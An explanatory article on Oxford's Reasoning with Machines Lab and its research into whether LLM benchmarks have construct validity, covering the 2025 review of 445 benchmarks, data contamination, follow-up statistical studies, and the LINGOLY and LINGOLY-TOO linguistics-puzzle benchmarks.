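# Oxford's Reasoning with Machines Lab and its research on whether AI benchmarks measure what they claim

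## The lab and the idea of construct validity

The Reasoning with Machines Lab (OxRML) is a research group at the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies how new technologies affect people. The lab works on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and that people use for answering questions and holding conversations. Much of its work concerns benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scoring rules that developers and researchers use to measure and compare models. The lab is best known for a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks, in which its members and their collaborators found weaknesses in almost every one. Lab members have also built puzzle benchmarks, run a trial of chatbots for medical advice and studied ways of explaining what models do.

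### People and programme

Adam Mahdi, an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, leads the lab and came to language models from medicine and mathematics. According to the institute's profile *Dr Adam Mahdi*, Mahdi joined in 2021 from Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering and had also held posts at the Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cambridge and at North Carolina State University. Mahdi worked mainly on health in those years and, according to an older university page, *Dr Adam MAHDI*, led OxCOVID19 from about February 2020, a project that applied statistics, mathematical modelling and machine learning to the pandemic. The lab still tests models in health care, among other settings.

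The lab recruits through the Oxford Internet Institute's master's and doctoral degrees in social data science, according to the Reasoning with Machines Lab's *Contact* page, and students lead much of its research. Andrew Bean, lead author of the 2025 review, studied applied mathematics at Yale and spent four years at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates before starting at Oxford, according to Bean's *cv*. Harry Mayne, whose first degree was in economics, is doing doctoral research on whether LLMs can produce reliable explanations of their own decisions, according to the institute's profile *Harry Mayne*. Ryan Othniel Kearns studied computer science and philosophy at Stanford, took the institute's master's degree and began a doctorate in October 2025. Kearns's doctorate applies metrology, the science of measurement, to AI systems, according to the institute's profile *Ryan Kearns*.

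Jude Khouja, a doctoral student since September 2023, draws on psychology to build models with social skills, according to the institute's profile *Jude Khouja*. Karolina Korgul, who began a doctorate in October 2024 after a master's degree at the institute, develops methods to anticipate and reduce the risks of advanced AI and is particularly interested in manipulation and deception, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. Several of these students also have ties to other parts of Oxford. For example, Mayne has a co-supervisor in the engineering department, and Kearns is an affiliate of a laboratory in the philosophy faculty.

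The institute's page for the lab gives no founding date, but papers and profiles give a rough one. The earliest paper in this line of work is LINGOLY, a benchmark of linguistics puzzles from June 2024. Bean and Mayne wrote it with six others, and Bean's home page, *Andrew M. Bean*, does not list Mahdi as an author. Mayne's institute profile, written in the second year of a doctorate that began in September 2023, already names the lab, so it existed by the academic year 2024–25. Some of the lab's characteristic work is probably older than its name.

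Two descriptions of the lab's programme differ. On its page *Reasoning with Machines AI Lab*, the Oxford Internet Institute emphasises benchmarking, how people interact with AI systems, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Nearly all the research areas listed there concern reasoning: how to test it, where it fails, how people rely on a model's reasoning, and how to keep tests from going out of date. Mahdi's current profile instead lists four subjects: how to evaluate LLMs, how people interact with them, AI safety, and "agentic AI for science". The lab uses nearly the same headings to describe itself on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agentic AI here means systems that carry out stages of research, such as finding literature, combining evidence and generating hypotheses. The safety heading covers topics from bias and toxicity to agents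 that pursue the wrong goals.

Interpretability is therefore no longer a heading, though some work on it continues. On the personal page *Harry Mayne*, Mayne calls mechanistic work "less of a priority for me at the moment" than whether models can explain their outputs in ordinary language. Evaluation and human interaction appear in both descriptions. The newer headings also depend on evaluation, because calling an agent reliable or a model safe requires some way to measure reliability or safety.

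### From phenomenon to claim

Researchers can't observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they infer it from how many questions a model answers correctly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 benchmarks, describes this procedure as a chain. A benchmark's makers start with a phenomenon, the ability or property they want to measure. They choose a task to stand in for the phenomenon and a metric to score the model's responses, then use the score to support a claim about the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, the metric is exact match with the correct answer, and the claim is about how well a model reasons mathematically.

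A model that scores 90 per cent on such a benchmark gave the expected answer to nine in ten of its questions under its scoring rule. Any broader claim is an inference, and it can fail at any step. The phenomenon may lack an agreed definition. Researchers disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, so two teams can publish harmlessness benchmarks that test different things. The metric can also be flawed even when the task is sound. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the press release for the review, gives the example of a logic puzzle that requires an elaborate answer format. A model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong is scored as if it could not reason.

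The last step, from score to claim, is where it is easiest to claim too much. When a model does well on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, people may conclude that it has a doctor's expertise, but as the press release points out, passing an exam is a small part of what doctors do. Even if the questions and marking are sound, the score is good evidence of how well the model answers exam questions but poor evidence that it has a doctor's expertise.

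### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about what the test is meant to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an essay for general readers, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of LinkedIn, which tells people who play its puzzle games that they are smarter than 95 per cent of chief executives. Speed at sudoku is decent evidence of skill at sudoku, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of intelligence.

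Construct validity comes from psychological testing. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a test's makers should investigate before publishing it, and found the existing notions of validity inadequate. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main innovation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which became the standard reference. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance", such as anxiety or intelligence. They argued that construct validity matters whenever the tester has no criterion that fully defines the quality in question. A tester can judge a spelling test by how well it agrees with dictation, but no single behaviour settles how anxious a person is.

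Their main example is a hypothetical test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them that they have failed a psychology exam. That number needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students would also sweat at the news. In the example, X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, as a measure of anxiety should. It has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aims or values, which counts against ambition. No single result establishes the interpretation, but the tester gains confidence in it as the pattern of correlations, including the missing ones, matches the theory of anxiety and fits rival explanations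 badly.

Cronbach and Meehl listed construct validity alongside other types, including content and predictive validity. Later writers made it the umbrella term, and Bean and colleagues follow that usage, treating the other types as different kinds of evidence for it. Five of these other types matter for the lab's work.

Content validity is the degree to which a benchmark's tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon it is meant to measure. AIME, an American mathematics exam, does not allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that suit arithmetic by hand. A benchmark built from those questions leaves out calculation with large numbers, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can do it.

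Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles the settings in which people will use the model. People ask models to write database queries from plain-language requests, for example. Questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe, a common test of "theory of mind", are further from ordinary use.

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later performance. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests applicants with blocks. The employer cares only whether the score predicts something useful about them on the job, not whether they can manipulate blocks.

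Convergent validity means that tests of the same phenomenon agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If MATH, FrontierMath, AIME 2024 and MathBench all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

The other half of that requirement is discriminant validity, which means that a test should agree less with tests of other things than with tests of the same thing. If scores on a maths benchmark followed scores on a reading test as closely as they followed other maths scores, the benchmark would be measuring something broader than mathematics.

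The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske put the names "convergent" and "discriminant" into circulation in 1959, but both patterns are already present in the anxiety example. *Quantifying construct validity* treats them as the core of the original idea and expresses them with a latent factor model, a standard tool of psychological statistics. In its simplest form, let θ be a model's unobserved mathematical ability. Its scores on two maths benchmarks are then

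x₁ = λ₁θ + ε₁ and x₂ = λ₂θ + ε₂,

where each λ, the loading, gives how strongly a benchmark depends on the ability, and each ε collects whatever is peculiar to that benchmark, including chance. If all the scores and abilities are on a standard scale and the ε terms are independent of the abilities and of each other, the correlation between the two benchmarks is λ₁λ₂. With loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, to take invented figures, it is 0.72. Now add a reading benchmark with a loading of 0.8 on reading ability, and suppose that reading and mathematical ability correlate at only 0.3 across models. Its correlation with the first maths benchmark should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.22. An observed value near 0.7 would suggest that both tests depend on some common ability, and the label "mathematical reasoning" would need defending. This is a practical worry with LLMs, because larger models tend to improve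 on many benchmarks at once.

Cronbach and Meehl also accepted evidence other than correlations, citing a scale of attitudes to the church whose makers checked that churchgoers and non-churchgoers scored differently. They warned that a surprising correlation between two tests does not show where the fault lies, since it may be in either test or in the idea that a single construct underlies both. The same problem arises when two reasoning benchmarks rank models differently.

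Applying the method to software raises a further difficulty. Human abilities go together in familiar ways. Someone who can add three-digit numbers can nearly always add five-digit ones, so an examiner need not test both. Bean and colleagues point out in their essay that extra digits, or a change to an unimportant detail in the question, may affect an LLM where a person would hardly notice. An exam that works well for people can therefore be much less valid for a model, even with the same questions.

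### Contamination

A model may also have been trained on a benchmark's questions or close variants of them, a problem called contamination. Developers train LLMs on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, and many benchmarks are public, so contamination can happen without anyone cheating. Training datasets are now so large that a thorough clean-up is unlikely, and Bean and colleagues describe contamination in their essay as "basically inevitable at this point".

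Contamination can break the chain from phenomenon to claim without changing the task or the metric. A reasoning benchmark is meant to test how a model reaches an answer, but a model that has memorized the answer can skip the reasoning and still be marked correct. This makes the model look better than it is, whereas an awkward answer format makes it look worse. Contamination can also undermine cross-checks between benchmarks. If two benchmarks have both leaked into the training data, their scores may agree because models remember both, and a researcher could mistake that agreement for convergent validity.

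Bean and colleagues' definition of contamination covers word-for-word copies as well as the memorisation of partial answers and closely related material, which a search for exact copies would miss. They also regard a slower process as contamination in effect, even though it requires no leak. Once a benchmark is popular, researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on it and drop the others, so over the years the field's methods come to fit that test.

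Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions of the same type and difficulty and comparing the scores. When researchers did this for GSM8K, performance dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues consider contamination the likely reason. Such a drop is strong evidence of contamination only if the new questions are no harder than the old ones, which researchers have to establish separately.

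Benchmark makers can also take precautions, such as keeping some questions private for later testing. They can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the published files so that developers can filter those files out of training data and outsiders can check whether a model reproduces the string. They can also use a program to generate new questions for each round of testing. A model can't answer new questions by recalling specific answers, but if the questions all follow one template, it may still have learned the template.

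## The 2025 review of 445 benchmarks and its reception

Contamination is one of the ways a benchmark score can mislead, and a benchmark's makers can check for many of these problems before they publish. In their 2025 review, Bean and colleagues read 445 benchmark papers to find out how often makers run such checks.

### How the reviewers chose and coded the papers

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three on machine learning (ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, 2018 to 2024) and three on language processing (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2020 to 2024). A keyword search kept the 2,189 papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Many of these described a new technique and reported its scores on existing benchmarks, so the team screened them with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The screening removed 1,251 papers that created no benchmark,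 92 that needed audio, video or other material beyond text and images, and 324 whose main contribution was something other than a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445.

To test the screening, the team sorted 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. The model had kept ten of these, eight of them correctly (80 per cent precision), and had rejected one of the nine that belonged in the review (89 per cent recall). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 84 per cent. Wrongly kept papers did little harm because the experts removed them later, but nobody rechecked the wrongly rejected ones. The recall estimate depends on only nine papers, so one more miss would have lowered it to 78 per cent.

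One expert coded each paper, answering questions about its phenomenon, task, metric and claims. For a random 46 papers a second expert did the same independently, and the two gave matching answers 68.1 per cent of the time on average. Some of those matches would happen by chance. The team therefore also calculated the Brennan–Prediger kappa,

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where P is the proportion of papers on which two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 0 if they agree only as often as people choosing answers at random, and 1 if they always agree. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, about halfway between the two.

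Reviewers agreed much more on some questions than on others. They agreed on 93 per cent of papers about whether to include them (κ = 0.870), but on only 54 per cent about whether the paper defined its phenomenon (κ = 0.073). On how closely the task resembled real use, which had five possible answers, they agreed on 32 per cent (κ = 0.146). Headline findings depend on the answers to both of these last two questions. Reviewers answered "yes" to the definition question for 78 per cent of all papers, and two people answering "yes" at random that often would agree on about 66 per cent of papers, more than the reviewers did. A different panel could easily have produced a different figure.

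### What the reviewers found

According to the reviewers, 78.2 per cent of papers defined the phenomenon they measured. Of those definitions, 52.2 per cent were widely agreed and 47.8 per cent were contested. This means that about 41 per cent of all benchmarks had a widely agreed definition, 37 per cent had a contested one and 22 per cent had none.

In its press release, the Oxford Internet Institute wrote instead that "around half" of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. That matches neither the 22 per cent with no definition nor the 59 per cent without an agreed one. It probably comes from the 47.8 per cent figure for contested definitions, which Bean and colleagues at one point treat as a share of all benchmarks. But a contested definition can still be clear. A team that states exactly what it means by "harmlessness" has done what the reviewers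 ask, even if other teams mean something different. On a web page summarising the review, Bean and colleagues are more careful, writing that roughly half the benchmarks lack "clear, uncontested definitions".

The same page and the paper's section of recommendations both put the proportion of benchmarks that reuse earlier benchmarks or exams at 38 per cent, which is too low according to the figures in the paper's results section. In that section, 38.2 per cent of benchmarks used human exams and other existing sources, and 42.6 per cent reused data from earlier benchmarks. Some papers did both, but the paper does not state the overlap, so the combined share could be anywhere from 42.6 to 80.8 per cent.

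Fewer than 10 per cent of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5 per cent used only artificial ones. Artificial tasks can isolate an ability better than real ones, so relying on them matters most when a benchmark's makers want to draw conclusions about practical use. Reviewers recorded only 23 cases in which the makers checked such conclusions by comparing their results with those from a more realistic setting, though the reviewers judged another 119 benchmarks to be realistic already.

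Only 16.0 per cent of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The press release concludes that reported differences could be due to chance, which is true of some of them. Suppose two models score 70 and 73 per cent on a benchmark of 500 questions. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, so the three-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points and the same gap is unlikely to be due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in LLM evaluation and safety, likewise cautions that many comparisons lack the analysis to support strong claims, but that this does not make every reported difference noise.

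Of the papers reviewed, 53.4 per cent offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid. Reviewers also asked whether each paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition, a result that has had much less attention. They answered "yes" in 435 cases and "no" in 18, and agreed with each other 93 per cent of the time. By this measure, benchmark authors seldom make claims beyond what they set out to test. Problems are more common earlier, in the definition, the choice of questions and the analysis.

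The reviewers checked for many possible weaknesses, which helps explain why they found at least one in nearly every paper. The lack of statistical comparisons alone gave 84 per cent of the papers a weakness. Stanford University (2025) reported that a team there had looked for serious flaws in thousands of benchmarks and found that 5 per cent could have them. The two results are compatible, because a paper can depart from good practice without its benchmark being seriously flawed.

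### The recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations with a 28-item checklist. They demonstrated the recommendations on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, which they chose because many researchers use it.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What Bean and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described arithmetic word problems for probing informal reasoning, and attributed their difficulty to reading comprehension and logical reasoning | Ratings of how much each problem demands of each skill |
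| Measure only the phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator, so that arithmetic would not interfere | A rule that lets every model answer with an expression, which the scoring program works out |
| Construct a representative dataset | Gave question writers varied prompts and had people test the questions | Reworded questions, because LLMs are sensitive to phrasing |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote the questions from scratch | Nothing |
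| Prepare for contamination | Took neither of the precautions in the next column | A canary string and a private set of questions |
| Use statistics to compare models | Used a large sample and reported standard deviations over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyse the errors | Published no error analysis | A classification of mistakes, which other researchers later made and used to improve models |
| Justify construct validity | Compared the dataset with earlier ones for quality and scale | A discussion of how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

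The researchers consider GSM8K "generally valid" as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, although contamination has probably helped to raise scores over time. They are more cautious about treating those scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

"Measuring What Matters" doesn't expect any benchmark to satisfy its whole checklist. Confidence intervals may take too much compute, for example, and multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but rarely resemble real use. The paper asks benchmark makers to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skip.

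No benchmark appears to have done this yet, but some have used the review in other ways. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a benchmark for finding relevant legal texts, takes its definition of construct validity from the review. It also uses the review's advice to criticise earlier benchmarks in its field, questioning how they sampled their questions and how precisely they specified the "context-awareness" they were meant to measure. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark to help German public bodies choose models, cites the recommendations and treats construct validity as directly relevant because its tasks have to reflect what those bodies need. These are signs that the review has influenced how people design benchmarks, but they don't show whether its checklist makes benchmarks better.

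### Press coverage and criticism

Some news coverage presented the review as a finding about AI itself. Gizmodo's *AI Capabilities May Be Overhyped on Bogus Benchmarks, Study Finds* had the subheading "They're dumber than you think and they might be cheating." The article quotes Mahdi making a narrower point in an interview with NBC News, that a child who correctly adds two and five has not shown a mastery of mathematical reasoning.

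The review can't support the headline's claim that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do. Researchers would have to compare the scores with a better measure of the same abilities to show that. Bean and colleagues coded papers, but did not rerun any models or estimate how far any score was from the truth. The flaws they found also don't all raise scores. For example, 21.1 per cent of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format, which can lower them. Gizmodo's description of the drop in GSM8K performance on new questions also suggests that the Oxford team ran the test, but the result came from an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, which the review cites.

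The team selected papers by conference and keyword, regardless of how many people used the benchmark, although Computing's *Experts uncover flaws in hundreds of AI safety and performance tests* described the sample as hundreds of "the most widely used tests". The authors acknowledge that their method leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review and those that appear in specialist venues. Some of the tests that developers rely on most could therefore be missing. Even so, about half the papers had at least one author from a company. The other limits the authors give are possible errors in the automated screening, a keyword search that may have missed older papers because terminology changed, and the small number of reviewers per paper.

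Researchers have mostly cited the review as established evidence, and there seems to be no published critique devoted to it. A few go further than the review itself. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a paper on power and injustice in AI evaluation, says that the systematic lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading, and guilty of overselling claims". Lacking validity is different from lacking evidence for it, however. Readers have less reason to trust a benchmark published without an argument for its validity, but it may still be a good test. Reviewing papers can reveal missing evidence, but researchers have to run models on the benchmarks to find out whether they work.

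### Testing validity with model scores

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was said to measure, set aside eight with unreliable or tightly clustered scores, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If the makers' claims are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do.

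Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with each other. The team then hid a fifth of the individual answers and tried to predict them, first with one ability score per model for a pair of benchmarks and then with a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores improved AUC by only 0.011 for pairs that combined reasoning with knowledge, less than the 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. The improvement was 0.062 for pairs that combined a test of refusing harmful requests with a test of refusing too much, so the method can detect a difference when there is one.

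Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models differently. One widely reported bias score, accuracy on a benchmark called BBQ, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A typical BBQ question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

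These results are more direct evidence of a validity problem than anything in the 2025 review, but they have other possible explanations. Desai and colleagues note that bias may have several parts that don't necessarily occur together, in which case weak agreement between bias tests would not be evidence that the tests are poor. They also did not separate out general ability, which could raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once and make reasoning and knowledge look alike.

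Kearns addresses a closely related problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis that Mahdi supervised. Latent factor models don't account for scale, which has no equivalent in people. When researchers apply them to LLMs, the main "ability" they find is largely a proxy for the model's size. A rival method from computer science, observational scaling laws, condenses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses those to predict performance on other tasks. It ignores measurement error, so it treats the quirks of particular benchmarks as ability, and its main component also tracks size.

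Kearns's structured capabilities model puts the two together. Scale informs capabilities, and capabilities produce scores with some measurement error. If s is a model's scale, θ its ability and x its score, the idea is roughly

θ = f(s) + u and x = λθ + ε,

where u is the part of the ability that scale does not explain, and λ and ε are the loading and error from the ordinary latent factor model. By modelling scale separately, a researcher can see whether two benchmarks still go together among models of similar size, which is better evidence that they measure the same thing.

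Kearns fitted the model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of scores. The model did better than the latent factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws. These results are good evidence that scale belongs in the model, but weaker evidence about what the remaining capabilities are, because someone still has to decide whether a given factor should be called "reasoning".

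That decision needs a theory, and Freiesleben (2026), a philosopher in Munich, argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the theory should come before the test. A nomological network, an idea from Cronbach and Meehl, maps how a construct relates to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. Freiesleben prefers this approach to two later accounts of validity. The first requires that the ability exist inside the model and cause the scores, which is hard to establish for an LLM. The second requires that the evidence justify a particular use of the scores, but it gives little help in defining "reasoning".

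In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers first draw the network. For reasoning, they might borrow from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers narrower tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. They would expect reasoning scores to rise with working memory and to be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Next, they build and validate a benchmark for each narrow task and combine the results into a reasoning score. Finally, they check whether many models' scores show the expected pattern. LLMs suit this approach better than people because a researcher can give the same model any number of tests.

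If the pattern does not appear, Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests before the network, because benchmark design is still immature, but accepts that a theory of human abilities may not fit LLMs. For example, the overlap between reasoning and knowledge that Desai and colleagues found could mean that the benchmarks are poor, or that the two abilities are much harder to separate in LLMs than in people.

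Freiesleben cites the 2025 review twice but does not discuss its method or its checklist. The first citation supports the point that LLM researchers are increasingly aware of construct validity. The second supports the claim that many benchmarks measure abilities unrelated to their target. That claim is stronger than what Bean and colleagues showed, since they identified designs that carry this risk but did not measure its effect. The checklist begins by defining one phenomenon and leaves comparison with similar benchmarks to the last recommendation, while Freiesleben wants the relations between abilities settled before anyone writes a question. The checklist is much easier for a single team to follow, because the network Freiesleben describes would need validated tests of several abilities, which few benchmark makers could produce alone.

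## Linguistics Olympiad puzzles as a test of reasoning

The lab designed its own puzzle benchmarks to rule out one alternative explanation for a high score on a reasoning test, that the model already knew the material. This is a narrower aim than that of Freiesleben's network. The puzzles come from linguistics Olympiads, competitions in which school students work out the grammar of languages they have never studied.

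### How a puzzle works

A typical puzzle gives a few sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, then asks for more translations. Here is a small one in an invented language:

| Invented language | English |
|---|---|
| rala tibe | The bird sings. |
| rala tibene | The birds sing. |
| gasa mopu | The child sleeps. |
| gasa mopuno | The children sleep. |
| gasa veli | The wolf sleeps. |

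The task is to translate "The wolves sing." *Gasa* appears in all three sentences about sleeping and always comes first, so verbs come first and *rala* means "sing". Only the nouns change in the plural. *Tibe* becomes *tibene* and *mopu* becomes *mopuno*, and the ending depends on the noun's vowels. *Tibe* has only *i* and *e*, which are pronounced at the front of the mouth, while *mopu* has only *o* and *u*, which are pronounced at the back. *Veli* has front vowels, so it takes *-ne*, and the answer is *rala veline*.

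Real puzzles have more data and several rules that interact. Some use other formats, such as matching words to a jumbled list of translations. Every puzzle should be solvable from the puzzle sheet alone.

### LINGOLY and the missing context

LINGOLY, a 2024 benchmark, contains 1,133 problems from 90 UK Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, according to *Can LLMs Solve and Generate Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2025). The puzzles have five levels of difficulty, from Breakthrough to Round 2. Claude Opus, the best model in the original tests, scored 92 per cent on Breakthrough puzzles about word structure, while human contestants averaged 44 per cent. On Round 2 puzzles of the same kind, it scored 25 per cent and the contestants again averaged 44 per cent.

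The puzzles and their solutions are on the Olympiad's website, and some of the languages, such as Nepali, have millions of speakers, so a model might have seen the puzzle or know the language. To check for this, LINGOLY also tested models with the context removed, meaning the example sentences and other information a solver needs. Nobody could translate "The wolves sing" into the invented language without the table above, so a correct answer without the context has to come from prior knowledge, memory of the puzzle or luck. LINGOLY then reported how much the context improved each model's score.

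Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025), in *UNVEILING*, ran a similar check on 45 of LINGOLY's translation puzzles and discarded 22 as contaminated. When Majmudar and Filatova tested OpenAI's o1, it solved 19 puzzles perfectly, mostly in well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish. They suspected that it was translating from prior knowledge of the languages instead of solving the puzzles. The perfect scores may also partly reflect easier puzzles, because only four of the 19 came from the two hardest levels.

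Subtracting the no-context score removes credit only for answers a model can give without help. Someone who half remembers school Italian might be unable to translate a sentence without help but still find an Italian puzzle easy, because the examples jog their memory. A model could benefit in the same way, and its adjusted score would include that benefit as if it were reasoning.

### How LINGOLY-TOO disguises a language

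Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, tried to make such knowledge useless by changing the spelling, which they call obfuscation. They started with 82 UK Olympiad puzzles containing 1,005 sub-questions. An annotator replaced each language's name with "Language X" and removed cultural and geographical clues that the solution didn't need. Experts then wrote a set of spelling rules for each puzzle, and a program used them to generate up to six new versions. Including the originals, this produced 1,203 questions and 6,995 sub-questions.

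The rules apply to graphemes, which are letters or groups of letters that stand for one sound, such as *sh*. Graphemes in a "set" can change places freely, while those in a "table" have to move together. If a solution depends on the pairs *p*/*b*, *t*/*d* and *k*/*g*, for example, *p* and *b* can become *t* and *d*, but *p* can't become *t* while *b* becomes *g*. In a "free table", some graphemes can also trade places within their group. All other graphemes stay fixed.

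In the invented language, *a* stays fixed because it is neither in the front group nor in the back group. The front vowels have to stay together, as do the back vowels, but the two groups can change places. The solution doesn't depend on the consonants, so they form a set. One valid obfuscation swaps *e* with *u* and *i* with *o*, and replaces each consonant with the next in the list *b, g, l, m, n, p, r, s, t, v*, with *v* becoming *b*:

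| Original | Obfuscated | English |
|---|---|---|
| rala tibe | sama vogu | The bird sings. |
| rala tibene | sama vogupu | The birds sing. |
| gasa mopu | lata nire | The child sleeps. |
| gasa mopuno | lata nirepi | The children sleep. |
| gasa veli | lata bumo | The wolf sleeps. |

The puzzle can still be solved the same way because every step has a counterpart. Verbs still come first, *vogu* has back vowels and takes *-pu*, and *nire* has front vowels and takes *-pi*. *Bumo* has back vowels, so "The wolves sing" is *sama bumopu*. Knowing the original vocabulary would help little.

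Swapping only *e* and *o* would damage the puzzle. The nouns would become *tibo*, *mepu* and *voli*, each with one front and one back vowel. A solver might still notice that *voli* has the same vowels as *tibo*, but the rule would no longer be related to pronunciation. Khouja and colleagues give a real example from Turkish, where the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, *-suz* after *o* or *u*, *-süz* after *ö* or *ü*, and *-sız* after *a* or *ı*. Any swap of letters has to keep each of those four pairs together.

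In the Somali puzzle, letters can be swapped only within separate sets. *T* becomes *d* after the throaty consonants *q*, *c*, *x* and the apostrophe, so those four can be swapped only with one another. *T*, *d*, *dh* and *sh* are never swapped because the solution depends on how they change. The other letters form sets of four, eight and five, which allows 24 × 24 × 40,320 × 120 arrangements, or about 2.8 billion. The program uses only the arrangements in which every swappable letter changes.

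The experts also kept loanwords that could help a solver. In a puzzle on the southern African language Taa, many contestants had started by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box", so the experts left its spelling unchanged. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medallists from outside the project audited a sample of the obfuscated puzzles and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

### The scores

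Khouja and colleagues give credit only for exact answers. In a puzzle on Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, the correct translation of "your iguana", with a plural "your", is *kahmanama*, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*. Most of the letters are right, but the possessive has the wrong form and is in the wrong place. If Sᵢⱼ is the share of correct answers on question j of puzzle i, and nᵢ is the number of questions in that puzzle, the overall score is

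M = (1/82) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ,

so every puzzle counts equally, however many questions it has.

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles. GPT-5 had the top score on the obfuscated ones, 0.48. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on the obfuscated puzzles when it could reason at length before answering and 0.30 when it could not. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.31 on its high reasoning setting and 0.13 on its low one, although many of its low-setting answers were blank because it ran out of space. On the obfuscated puzzles, GPT-5 scored 0.81 at the easier Breakthrough level but about 0.31 at the harder Round 2 level.

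The researchers also calculated a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result across the versions of each question. GPT-5's score fell to 0.29, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. Some of that fall would happen even if spelling made no difference. A model with an 80 per cent chance of answering each version correctly would get all six right only 26 per cent of the time if its errors were independent.

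### Does a lower score mean memorisation?

Khouja and colleagues distinguish memorisation (having seen the puzzle) from knowledge (here, mostly knowing the language). To separate the two, they tested four models on five 2025 UK competition puzzles that were not yet online.

| Model | Original | Obfuscated | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
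| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All four did worse after obfuscation, even though none could have memorised the answers. Five puzzles are too few to estimate the size of the drop, but the result is good evidence that memorised answers are not the whole explanation.

There is also direct evidence that models use knowledge of the languages. With the context removed, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on the original puzzles and 0.02 on the obfuscated ones. Its correct answers included a Welsh translation of "A doctor went to Wales" that it can only have produced by knowing Welsh. Obfuscation also lowered scores most in widely spoken languages, by 0.59 on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and by 0.57 on an Italian one. At the two hardest levels, the drop grew significantly with the number of speakers.

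Tokenisation could also explain that last pattern. Before an LLM processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are fragments that were common in the text used to build the tokeniser. A familiar Italian word may be one or two tokens, while its obfuscated version may break into many odd pieces. Well-documented languages have the most suitable tokens before obfuscation, so they would lose the most and show larger drops.

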